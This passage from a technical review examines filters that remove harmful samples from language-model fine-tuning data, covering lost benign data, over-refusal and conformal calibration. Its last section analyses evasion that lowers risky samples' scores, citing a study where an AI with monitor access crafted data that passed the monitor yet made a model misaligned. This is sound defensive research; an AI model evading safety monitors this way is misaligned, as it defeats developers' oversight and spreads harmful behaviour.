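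The evidence for this is suggestive. The gap is 2.4 points, but standard deviations across three runs of the same method were 0.8 to 1.8 points at this level of contamination, so part of the gap may be chance. Choi and colleagues also point out that perfect filtering did not reduce the harmful share to zero. That is weaker support, because a moderation model with false alarms would flag some answers even from a perfectly safe model, and the paper doesn't report the harmful share before fine-tuning. On the other hand, the moderation model came from the same project as the labels, which should have favoured the labels over SAFT.

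Random removal also lowered the harmful share by 3.4 points. It left about 30% of the training samples harmful, so the improvement must come from training on less data. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, because random removal helped Llama 2 at all five contamination levels that Choi and colleagues tried, by 1.8 to 3.4 points. The ranking therefore accounts for about 7.9 of the 11.3 points that SAFT gained over no filter.

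The ranking contributed less on another dataset. Choi and colleagues set the cutoff with their original labelled samples and applied the filter to 3,000 conversations from Anthropic, an unknown share of which were harmful. SAFT reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.7% to 14.8%, but removing data at random reduced it to 16.3%. More than 60% of the reduction therefore came from having less data. Without the random control, that part would have been attributed to SAFT's ranking.

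Random removal does not always help. It made one of Reddy and colleagues' models easier to attack, so a developer has to run the control each time instead of assuming a standard correction. Training every version for the same number of steps would show whether a gain comes from shorter training, although the model would then see the remaining samples more often.

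## What wrongly removed data costs

A limit on the share of false flags is useful only if removing benign samples does real damage. Developers who always remove the top 20% of samples assume that it does little. Removing benign samples could harm the model in four ways: it has less data to learn from, it loses a topic or skill that those samples taught, it starts to refuse harmless requests, or it loses examples that taught it to refuse harmful ones. Tests suggest that having less data does little harm when the dataset is large and general. The other three harms affect some topics and requests more than others, and most benchmarks would miss them.

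### Test scores after losing a fifth of the data

Reddy and colleagues published the fullest set of scores. They gave their four models six tests of ability and one of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, after training on all of Tulu 3, on a random 80% of it, and on SafeTulu, the version without the 20% that their gradient score ranked highest:

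| Test | All data | Random 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 29.3% | 31.1% | 31.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 68.5% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Harder math (MATH 500) | 40.0% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Python programming (MBPP) | 55.3% | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 45.1% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| Harmless requests refused (ORBench) | 68.6% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

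Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Across all four models and six ability tests, the largest drop from training on SafeTulu instead of the full data was one percentage point. SafeTulu models also scored half a point higher on average than models trained after random removal, so removing these samples reduced ability no more than removing random ones. Qwen's score for following instructions rose by 9 points after filtering, but this is weak evidence of a real gain because the unfiltered score had a standard error of 7.4 and random removal raised it by 8 points.

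The evidence on lost performance is limited. Reddy and colleagues list a single number of training steps, 2,297. If they used it for every dataset, the filtered models trained for just as long and saw the remaining samples more often, so the scores reflect less varied data, not less training. The three smaller models scored between 19% and 28% on the medical exams, about what guessing would give, so that test could hardly have detected a loss. When Reddy and colleagues tested removing 5% to 40% of the data, they reported only attack success, so the effect of heavier filtering on performance is unknown.

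A different filter may also hurt performance more, even when it removes the same share of the data. When they removed 20% with the gradient score of He and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B scored 23.5% on school math, compared with 31.9% after random removal. The standard error was 4.9 points, so this is only tentative evidence.

### Helpfulness with more than half the data gone

Choi and colleagues lowered the cutoff in their SAFT filter until it discarded more than half of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. Only 900 of the pairs were labeled harmful, so the filter must have removed at least 600 of the 2,100 benign ones. The researchers' measures of helpfulness stayed about the same.

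Those measures are weak. Choi and colleagues scored the model's answers to test questions labelled benign by their textual similarity to reference answers. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order in both texts, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. Both can give a low score to a good answer that differs from the reference and a high score to a wrong answer that resembles it.

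BLEURT scores also barely changed during the experiment. Llama 2 scored 0.504 after training on data that was 30% harmful and 0.511 after training on benign data alone. Across all contamination levels and filters, its score stayed between 0.498 and 0.526, while the share of harmful answers ranged from 27.6% to 40.9%. The stable score could mean that the filter did no damage, or that BLEURT was too insensitive to show it. Choi and colleagues did not test math, programming or any other specific skill.

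### Changes in what the model refuses

The alternatives to SafeTulu did worst on over-refusal. Filtering with the language model judge raised the share of harmless requests refused from 49.5% to 57.3% on Olmo 2 1B and from 68.6% to 73.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. After random removal, the shares were 47.7% and 63.8%. The other two models showed no clear change from the full data.

One possible reason is that safety datasets contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, each with a helpful answer. A judge that reacts to alarming words may remove these, leaving the model with fewer examples of when not to refuse. But the gradient filter removed similar shares of the same datasets without a clear rise in over-refusal, so the cause would have to be which samples each filter removed.

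Filters can also remove examples that protect the model, as both of these filters seemed to do at a 40% share. Research on pretraining suggests that even harmful text can protect a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews two studies in which models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models pretrained with it.

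O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. A model can't state precise scientific facts it never learned, but it needs no special knowledge to comply with a harmful request, and it may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford (2026) report results that fit this idea in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Models pretrained on data with medical text removed learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data. Most safety filters for fine-tuning data try to prevent compliance, so this reasoning suggests that filtering will work less well for them.

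### Which samples the filters remove

Filters flag some kinds of samples much more often than others. Zhang and colleagues compared the 1,000 Dolly samples that DataShield ranked highest for each of three models with the 1,000 it ranked lowest. Brainstorming and open questions were much more common at the top, and their answers were longer. Classification, extracting facts from a passage and answering questions about a supplied text were more common at the bottom. For example, one top-ranked sample is a request for views on parenting, while a bottom-ranked one is a question about whether cats have wings.

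Removing the top of this ranking would therefore leave a dataset with a larger share of short, closed tasks. That might suit a company sorting customer emails but hurt one building a writing assistant. Zhang and colleagues did not report any test of general ability after filtering, so the size of the loss is unknown. They do ask how to design data that is both safe and useful for tasks that need long answers.

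Reddy and colleagues report how much of each part of Tulu 3 their two filters removed when set to 20% overall:

| Part of Tulu 3 | Gradient filter | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Math solved with Python code | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Math in the style of GSM8K | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Math written for invented characters | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Programming instructions (Code Alpaca) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| Multilingual instructions (Aya) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
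| Human-written instructions (No Robots) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 54.2% | 87.5% |

The gradient filter removed GSM8K-style problems at more than twice the rate of problems solved with code. Within the math data, it tended to remove word problems worked out in prose and to keep those that set up equations. In two multilingual datasets, it removed English samples at 1.46 and 1.73 times the average rate. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and do not claim that the features themselves cause harm.

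Filtering by the judge's scores removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven parts of the dataset, covering math, code, tables and science. The rates are probably so similar because the judge gave almost everything in these parts a 0. Its scores were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the filter randomly chose which samples to remove when scores tied at the cutoff, so it would have had to discard some of the zeros this way to reach 20%. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and roughly three-quarters of the judge's removals were random.

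Some of these removals may not be false flags. A brainstorming sample is benign by its content, but DataShield flags it because such samples seem to weaken refusals. The developer loses a useful example in either case, yet the cost rule assigns no cost to removing a risky sample. If removing any sample costs 1 and keeping a risky one costs c, the developer should remove a sample when its probability of being risky exceeds 1/c, rather than the cost rule's 1/(1 + c). At a cost ratio of 50, this raises the threshold only from 1.96% to 2%. When the two costs are equal, it raises the threshold from 50% to 100%, so the developer removes nothing.

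### Losses that an average hides

The SafeTulu scores can't rule out a loss in brainstorming, because the tests cover only knowledge, math, programming and following instructions, where a program can check the answer. Even if a test included brainstorming, the loss might not show. If brainstorming made up 5% of the questions and the model's score on those fell by 20 points, the average would fall by one point, which is no more than the chance differences Reddy and colleagues saw.

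*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of concentration in real data. The researchers trained models on protein sequences, much as a language model trains on text, and removed viral proteins from the training data to make the models worse at predicting them. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral datasets. It fell by 0.342 for the six datasets from retroviruses, but by only 0.018 for nine from the influenza family. The researchers intended this loss, but an unintended loss could be just as uneven.

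The remedy is to report false flags by group. Suppose that 980 of the 9,800 benign samples in the invented dataset are brainstorming samples, and that they score 1 on average instead of 0. A cutoff of 2 then gives:

| Benign samples | Number | Wrongly flagged | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 980 | 155 | 15.9% |
| Everything else | 8,820 | 201 | 2.3% |
| All | 9,800 | 356 | 3.6% |

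The overall loss is only 3.6%, but brainstorming loses about one sample in six. Limiting the false discovery rate would not prevent this, because the rate pools false flags from all categories.

The simplest report groups the data by topic, language, task type and answer length, and gives the share of each group that the filter removes. This requires no risk labels. An unusually high share shows where to look, but someone has to label samples from that group to find out whether the flags are wrong. With 100 known benign brainstorming samples, the estimate of the 15.9% loss would typically be off by about 4 points. It also helps to test the trained model separately on each group that matters to its users.

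A developer could then give each group its own cutoff by ranking samples only against known benign samples from the same group. Brainstorming would need a cutoff of 3 to lose the same 2.3% of benign samples as the other groups. But if risky brainstorming samples score 3 on average, like the other risky samples, the filter would catch only half of them instead of 84%.

### Trade-off curves from pretraining

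To choose a cutoff, a developer needs to know how changing it affects both safety and usefulness. Several studies of pretraining filters measured both, but their results don't transfer directly to fine-tuning. Pretraining uses far more data, and its filters are meant to keep knowledge out of a model, while fine-tuning filters are meant to preserve the model's refusals.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on data filtered at different cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.939, accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for prose, code, math and general knowledge did not drop significantly.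 Filtering too aggressively harmed ordinary chemistry and biology first.

Rathi and Radford found the same kind of spillover when they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens to suppress medical knowledge. Stricter filtering also made their models worse at biology. For the same loss of medical ability, masking individual tokens harmed biology less than removing whole documents did.

In the protein study, extra filtering brought rapidly diminishing returns. For models with 650 million parameters, removing 0.11% of the entries raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing 4.8%, about 42 times as many, raised it by 0.161. Error on other proteins hardly changed. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between the filters are uncertain.

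These studies provide little evidence about how much simply having less data hurts a model. Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger pool to keep their filtered and unfiltered datasets the same size. O'Brien and colleagues, like Maiwald and colleagues, trained filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens. A company fine-tuning on its own records usually has no extra documents to replace those it removes.

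### From a curve to a cost ratio

The cost rule needs the ratio c between the harm of keeping one risky sample and the loss from removing one benign sample. A trade-off curve can supply it if the developer also knows roughly how many of the removed samples were risky. Suppose that filtering removes R risky and B benign samples, lowers a harm score by H points and lowers a usefulness score by U points. Then

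c = w × (H / R) / (U / B),

where w is the number of usefulness points that the developer would give up to lower the harm score by one. No experiment can determine w.

The results of O'Brien and colleagues allow a worked example. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, 8.42% of the total. When a classifier checked those documents and removed only the ones it rated above 0.5, 0.94% of all documents went. If those were the risky ones, the strict filter removed 0.94% that were risky and 7.48% that were benign. (It also filtered a much shorter final stage of training, which this calculation ignores.)

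The average score on two tests of hazardous biology knowledge fell from 39.66% to 29.90%, so H is 9.76. The average on four general tests fell from 56.05% to 55.53%, so U is 0.52. If the developer values a point on each equally, w is 1 and

c = (9.76 / 0.94) / (0.52 / 7.48) ≈ 150.

Keeping a risky document would then be about 150 times as bad as losing a benign one. But the answer depends heavily on how the developer measures usefulness:

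| Measure of usefulness | Change after filtering | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four tests | −0.52 points | 150 |
| Average without LAMBADA | −0.76 points | 100 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) only | −1.71 points | 45 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) only | +0.15 points | none, as there is no loss |

LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, is especially unstable. The five models that O'Brien and colleagues compared scored between 47.1% and 54.1% on it, and every filtered model beat the unfiltered one. With a different version of the filter, the average of the four tests rose by 1.8 points, mostly because of LAMBADA. Because the test is so unstable, these gains are weak evidence that removing benign documents improves a model.

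Switching benchmarks can raise the ratio from 45 to 150, which lowers the cutoff for the invented dataset from 1.53 to 1.13. The lower cutoff discards about 1,270 benign samples instead of 620 and catches only 8 more risky ones.

Using the total effect of a filter is a further weakness, because a cutoff should depend on the effect of the last samples removed. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the same filter for most of pretraining and a looser one for the final stage. The most strictly filtered model scored only 0.48 points lower than this one on hazardous knowledge and 2.35 points lower on general ability. To justify this last step, a point of hazardous knowledge would have to be worth about 5 points of general ability, compared with 0.05 for the strict filter as a whole.

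Even the 0.48 is doubtful, because it averages a 2.33-point fall on one test of hazardous knowledge and a 1.38-point rise on the other. To get a usable ratio for fine-tuning, a developer would need to train several models with different random seeds on each side of a proposed cutoff, then test them on the skills the removed samples were meant to teach.

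## Whether the calibration data resemble the data being filtered

Conformal p-values are valid only if the calibration set contains no risky samples and its scores have the same distribution as those of the benign samples being filtered. Fine-tuning data rarely meet either condition. Risky samples hidden in the calibration set make the filter miss other risky samples, and benign samples on topics missing from the calibration set get falsely flagged. Both errors happen even when nobody is trying to evade the filter.

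### Risky samples in a "clean" set

A developer who needs 10,000 benign samples will usually take them from a public dataset that nobody has read in full. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measures false alarms on Dolly, the school mathematics set GSM8K and three other datasets, and warns that a few of the queries or responses may be unsafe. Even samples labelled benign can be unsafe. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a record with that label that asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system. The problem is worse if risk means effect on the trained model, because no reader would flag the damaging lists and math problems that He and colleagues found in Alpaca.

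Suppose a calibration set in the running example has 999 samples. If all are benign, about one scores above 3.08, and a new sample with that score has a p-value near 0.002. If ten are risky, about five of those ten also score above 3.08, and the p-value rises to nearly 0.007.

If even 1% of the calibration set is risky, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can end up flagging nothing. It counts those samples as benign, and they make up nearly all the calibration samples with high scores. If 2% of the data being filtered is risky, the estimated share of false flags never falls below 1%/2%, or 50%, however high the cutoff. A procedure set to allow 10% false flags then flags nothing, and a larger calibration set doesn't help. It can flag samples reliably only if the risky share of the calibration set is below 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. At 0.1%, it catches about 73 of the 200 risky samples instead of 94.

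Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out the effect on false flags. With n₀ benign and n₁ risky calibration samples, the chance that a benign sample gets a p-value of α or less is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F₁),

where F₁ is the average share of the risky calibration samples that score at or below the cutoff for α. With ten risky samples in 999 and α at 1%, F₁ is about 38% and the bound is 0.4%. The filter makes fewer than half the false flags it is allowed, and pays for this by catching 62% of risky samples instead of 75%.

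If the risky calibration samples score low, as some did in the misordered rankings of Wang and colleagues, the error can instead raise the false-flag rate. But F₁ can't exceed 1, so in this example the rate could rise only from 1% to 1.01%. A little contamination can therefore cause many misses but hardly any extra false flags.

### Reading the highest calibration scores

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration samples to get rid of risky ones also removes the benign samples that show how high a benign score can be. For example, if 100 of 10,000 calibration samples are risky, deleting the top 100 removes about 63 risky samples and 37 benign ones. The procedure, set to keep false flags to 10% of all flags, then puts the cutoff near 2.57, where 27% of its flags are false.

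Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which has a person label the highest-scoring calibration samples and removes only the risky ones. In the same example, reading the top 50 takes less than an hour and finds about 43 risky samples. The other 57 risky samples stay in the set, but they score below about 3.18, so they no longer distort the p-values of samples scoring above that point. The procedure now catches about 86 risky samples, up from none.

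They tested the method on six image datasets with 50 labels and a target false-flag rate of 1%. The table gives the actual rates, averaged over the datasets:

| Outliers in the calibration set | No cleaning | Top scores deleted | Label-Trim | All outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Deleting the top scores failed even though the number deleted matched the true number of outliers. At the three contamination levels, Label-Trim caught 17%, 52% and 79% more outliers than no cleaning, while perfect cleaning caught 17%, 55% and 96% more. Using the 50 labels to build a random clean set caught no outliers, because the smallest p-value that 50 samples can give is about 2%.

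The theorem covers fewer cases than these results do. It guarantees that the false-flag rate at a fixed α exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), provided the number of labels is no more than α(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration samples. The running example needs p-values near 0.001, so with 10,000 calibration samples the theorem covers only ten labels. Bashari and colleagues found that the error rate stayed within its target on one dataset when they used more labels than that limit, but their target was 2%, which is much easier to meet than 0.1%.

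### When trimming helps

Some developers can't label anything and will trim by another signal, such as the source of a sample. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, gives a way to judge whether this is worthwhile. If a share ε of the calibration set is contaminated, and trimming keeps a share p_c of the clean samples and p_d of the contaminated ones, the contamination left is

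ε × p_d / ((1 − ε) × p_c + ε × p_d).

Contamination stays at 1% if a rule keeps benign and risky samples at the same rate, but a rule that keeps 95% of benign samples and 10% of risky ones would cut it to 0.11%, low enough for the procedure to work in the running example.

Trimming also distorts the benign scores of a calibration set that is already clean whenever the samples it keeps tend to score lower than the ones it removes. Wang shows that this distortion equals a covariance between being kept and having a low score. The ideal trimming signal therefore separates risky samples from benign ones but is unrelated to the risk score among benign samples, which makes deleting the highest risk scores the worst choice.

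Wang's experiments concern prediction intervals, where the equivalent of a false flag is a clean case that falls outside its interval. In a simulation with 20% contamination and a 10% target, the error rate was 12.9% without trimming, 10.5% with a trimming score that identified almost all the contamination, and 12.5% with a score that didn't separate the two groups. Trimming also made little difference with census data, where Wang treated California as clean and other states as contamination. Trimming with three standard anomaly scores kept about 95% of both groups and changed the error rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. A developer who trims a public dataset with a generic anomaly score could easily see as little effect.

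### Wrong labels

A developer can label a random sample of the dataset being filtered, as conformal selection requires, instead of using calibration data from elsewhere. The calibration samples then come from the same distribution as the rest of the dataset, but their labels may be wrong.

Labelling a risky sample benign has the same effect as contamination. If the labeller misses some fraction of the risky samples, the estimated share of false flags can't fall below that fraction, however many labels there are. The language model judge in the earlier auditing example missed 12.9% of risky samples, so a procedure using its labels and set to allow 10% false flags would flag nothing. Set to allow 20%, it would work, and about 9% of its flags would be false.

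Labelling a benign sample as risky has the opposite effect, because the sample drops out of the count of benign high scores. Suppose a labeller is swayed by the same alarming words that raise the risk score, and labels 40% of the high-scoring benign samples as risky. With no other errors, a 10% limit on false flags would actually allow about 17%.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, found both effects in simulations. Noise that made ordinary candidates look like good ones pushed the false discovery rate over its limit, and noise in the other direction cost a lot of power. Even noise that was zero on average reduced power by more than 20%. Their correction gives each sample labelled benign the weight

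w(x) = P(benign | x) / P(labelled benign | x),

and estimates the number of false flags by adding up these weights above the cutoff, instead of counting samples. They tested it on California income records after flipping some of the labels at random. It stayed close to each limit from 5% to 20% and selected substantially more correct cases than the uncorrected method.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of large amounts of data, and calculating the weights requires each sample's probability of being benign, called the local false discovery rate. In the running example, a sample at 3.08 has a 30% chance of being benign. Given the judge's error rates, its weight is 0.79, but it would be 0.59 if the developer estimated that chance at 15%. Yu and colleagues tested selections in which the target cases were common. These probabilities are much harder to estimate when only 2% of samples are risky.

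### Benign samples on unfamiliar topics

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a sample's score is compared with the calibration set, so a harmless question about drug doses or malware may well score as unusual if that set contains everyday instructions. Language can have a similar effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a text's unsafe score. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a cutoff set on curated benign prompts may give a very different false-flag rate on real users' prompts.

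Suppose that 980 of the 9,800 benign samples in the running example are about computer security and score 1 on average instead of 0, but the developer calibrates on a large general set that contains no security samples. With a target of 10% false flags, the procedure puts the cutoff near 3.0 and flags about 134 samples. Of these, 34 are benign, so the actual share of false flags is 25%. Security samples account for 22 of the 34. If they scored 2 on average, about 70% of the flags would be false.

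*ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a general bound for such shifts. The false-flag rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the benign calibration samples and the benign new samples, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example with a mean of 1, this distance is 0.038. At a p-value cutoff of 0.001, the bound is 3.9%, but the true rate is about 0.3%. The bound is correct but far too loose for setting a cutoff this small.

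Changing the inputs after calibration does not always push errors above the chosen limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated a rule for when a model should answer a question, with a 10% limit on errors, and then changed the prompt. With more formal wording, the error rate was 7.8%. When the prompt asked for explicit reasoning, the error rate was 20.3%, and recalibrating on such prompts lowered it to 6.7%.

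A cutoff can be set without benign calibration data. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, block a request if it is close enough to known harmful requests, and set the cutoff to capture 90% of those known requests. They chose harmful references because benign requests vary widely between datasets and domains. However, a cutoff set this way doesn't limit how many benign requests are wrongly blocked.

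### Weighting the calibration samples

If the calibration set contains some security samples, but too few, the developer can make each of them count for more. The weight w(x) is the density of samples like x among the benign new data divided by their density in the calibration set. The p-value of a new sample x then becomes

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration samples scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration samples).

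With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) shows that weighting brought the measured false discovery rate back under control in one simulated shift.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration samples are about security, or 1%, compared with 10% of the new data. Each of those 100 gets a weight of 10, and the others get 0.91. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, summarise what such weights cost as an effective sample size,

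n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which here is about 5,500. They caution that this number says nothing about where the heavy weights fall. In the example, about two security samples score above 3, and they carry two-thirds of all the weight above that point. The cutoff depends mostly on those two, although the effective sample size runs to thousands. Heavy weights also raise the smallest p-value a new sample can get, from 0.00009 for an ordinary sample to 0.001 for a security one. And a topic that is missing from the calibration set can't be recovered by any weight.

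The weights are estimates. For a selection method that uses weighted p-values, Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a bound under which the false discovery rate can be multiplied by roughly the square of the largest error in any weight. Weights that are wrong by a factor of 1.5 could turn a 10% limit into 22.5%. A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell the calibration set from the new data, but the new data include risky samples. The classifier then gives extra weight to the kinds of text where risky samples are common, which raises the risky samples' p-values, so the filter misses some of them.

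Even with the right weights, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its limit. Jin and Candès had left open whether this could happen, because weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence that the usual proof needs. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, November 2026) gives two counterexamples, computed in exact arithmetic. In one, with 80 calibration samples, eight new samples and a 10% limit, the true rate is 11.4%.

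Lim also proved that the worst relative excess is of order

√(B × m / (n × q)),

where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. A rule of thumb that covered all the worst cases Lim found, for B up to a tenth of n, multiplies this by 0.17. For the security example, with B at 11 and 10,000 samples in each set, the rule would allow an excess of 178%, so it gives no useful assurance. But the largest excess in any of the searches was 51%, which would turn 10% into about 15%, and it required extreme weights. Lim's results also suggest that the excess tends to be smaller in outlier detection, which is closer to a safety filter, than in the selection problems that produced the worst rates. Wrong weights are probably a greater danger than this failure of the procedure. Jin and Candès have a separate selection method that keeps the limit exactly when the weights are known.

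### Calibrating each group separately

A simpler remedy is to give each topic, language or source its own calibration set, as in the brainstorming example. The ordinary proof then applies within each group, and the developer doesn't need to estimate any weights. In a physics application, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) compared shared and separate calibration sets across six groups of ordinary events, whose p-values should average 0.5. The group averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66 with a shared set, but stayed at 0.5 in every group with separate sets.

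The next table compares the methods on the security example, assuming that 20 of the 200 risky samples are about security, that all risky samples score 3 on average, and that the calibration sets are very large:

| Calibration | Risky samples caught | Security ones among them | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| General set, no correction | 100 | 10 | 25% |
| Weighted by topic | 55 | 5 | 10% |
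| Separate by topic | 85 | 3 | 10% |

Weighting raises the cutoff to 3.6 for all samples. Separate calibration raises it only for security samples, to about 4.1, and catches 30 more risky samples overall, but it leaves 17 of the 20 risky security samples in the data. A developer most concerned about security needs a better score for that topic, because no calibration method can separate risky samples from safe ones when their scores overlap.

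Each group also needs its own calibration data. The running example requires p-values near 0.001, which takes at least roughly 960 benign samples per group. With only 100 security samples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so the procedure can't flag any security sample it filters. Covering ten topics in eight languages would take about 77,000 samples, or nearly 1,300 hours of reading at one sample a minute. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves exact guarantees for separate groups and shows that a group below a minimum size must use the most extreme cutoff.

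Looser limits on the error rate need much less calibration data. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), recalibrating on 25 labelled prompts from a new dataset restored control of a model's error rate in every case, though the model then answered fewer questions. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) handles groups of 32 to 355 people by moving each group's cutoff towards the overall one, with the largest shifts for small groups. This makes the cutoffs more stable, but a small group's cutoff then mostly inherits the errors of the shared calibration set.

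### What unlabelled scores can show

Before anyone reads a sample, the developer can check whether a topic is missing from the calibration set, whether each group is large enough to produce the p-values the procedure needs, and whether a few large weights dominate the upper scores.

A difference in topic usually shows in the p-values too. When most samples are benign, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the security example, about 4,570 of the 10,000 would exceed 0.5 instead of the expected 4,900 or so, a gap far too large to be chance. The source is clear when the p-values are grouped by topic, since the benign security samples average 0.24 rather than about 0.5. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) turns this kind of evidence into a formal test of whether the share of outliers in a data source exceeds a limit. The test becomes more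 powerful with more data from the source.

But the scores can't show whether the unusual samples are risky. Storey's estimate, applied to the same p-values, would be about 870 risky samples instead of 200. A customer who uploads malware tutorials and one who uploads lessons on preventing malware could produce the same histogram. Reading the flagged samples quickly shows which are risky. In the example, about 32 of the 134 flagged samples are security samples, and 22 of those are benign.

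Contamination of the calibration set is harder to notice. If the calibration set contains the same share of risky samples as the data being filtered, with the same scores, the p-values spread evenly and the procedure flags almost nothing, just as it would if both sets were clean. Wang notes more generally that the error rate on clean cases can't be worked out from contaminated data alone without further assumptions. Checking for contamination therefore requires an independent set of clean samples or some labels, and the best samples to label first are those with the highest calibration scores.

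## What evasion does to the scores

Someone who writes training data to evade a filter can lower the scores of risky samples without changing the scores of benign ones. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that an AI system with access to a safety monitor produced data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. Whether a cutoff still works after such evasion depends on how far the risky scores fall.

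### Moving the risky scores

In the running example, suppose evasion lowers the average score of the 200 risky samples from 3 to 1, while the 9,800 benign samples still average 0. The AUROC then falls from 0.983 to 0.76. Reddy and colleagues measured an even lower AUROC, 0.604, for one of their models without any evasion, so a weak score causes the same problem as a customer deliberately evading the filter.

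The table shows how many of the 200 risky samples each rule removes as the samples' average score falls. The fixed cutoff of 1.49 comes from applying the cost rule to the original scores, with a miss weighted 50 times as heavily as a false flag. The last two rows assume that the developer somehow learns the new distribution exactly and recalculates the cutoff.

| Rule | Average 3 | Average 2 | Average 1 | Average 0 |
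|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDR limit of 10% | 94 | 8 | fewer than 1 | almost none |
| Fixed cutoff of 1.49 | 187 | 139 | 62 | 14 |
| Top 20% | 196 | 173 | 110 | 40 |
| Cost rule, recalculated | 187 | 169 | 140 | 200 |
| Its false flags | 663 | 1,580 | 3,090 | 9,800 |

At an average of 1, the recalculated cutoff is about 0.48. It catches 140 risky samples and produces about 3,090 false flags. If each miss counts as 50 and each false flag as 1, the weighted error is about 6,100, compared with about 7,550 for the old cutoff and 10,000 with no filter. Perfect knowledge of the new distribution therefore reduces the old cutoff's error by only a fifth, because the two groups now overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them. Removing the top 20% gives a weighted error of about 6,400, nearly as low as the recalculated cutoff, but only because it was already discarding so much data.

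In the last column, the scores carry no information, so every sample has the same 2% chance of being risky. This is just above the cost rule's 1.96% cutoff for removal, so the rule removes the whole dataset.

### A valid limit and no protection

When the risky samples' average score is 1, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags nothing in about four datasets out of five. In the rest, it usually flags a sample or two, and about half of those flags are false. Half of one-fifth is about 10%, so the false discovery rate stays within its limit. The actual rate is 9.8%, the same as before the evasion.

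The limit still holds because its proof uses only the p-values of benign samples, which evasion hasn't changed. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, point out that the guarantee holds whatever distribution the other p-values have. They also describe the extreme case where the two groups are indistinguishable. A flag is then as likely to be false as a sample is to be benign, so the procedure can stay within the limit only by flagging nothing in 90% of runs.

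A developer could therefore truthfully claim that at most 10% of flags are wrong, on average over runs, even though the filter no longer works. A larger calibration set would not help, since it only describes the benign scores more precisely. A run with no flags is also not good evidence that a dataset is clean, because the filter flags nothing in nine out of ten clean datasets and four out of five evasive ones.

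The reversed null hypothesis limits the risky share of the samples kept, but only if the known risky samples score like the risky ones in the data. After evasion, they no longer do. With the original scores, a cutoff of 1.68 keeps the risky share at 0.2%. After evasion, the same cutoff leaves 150 risky samples in the data, or 1.6% of those kept, which is eight times the limit.

### Estimating the risk from the same scores

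In practice, the developer doesn't know the new distribution. The cost rule has to estimate the benign share from the scores, and that estimate now tends to be too high, which makes the data look safer than it is.

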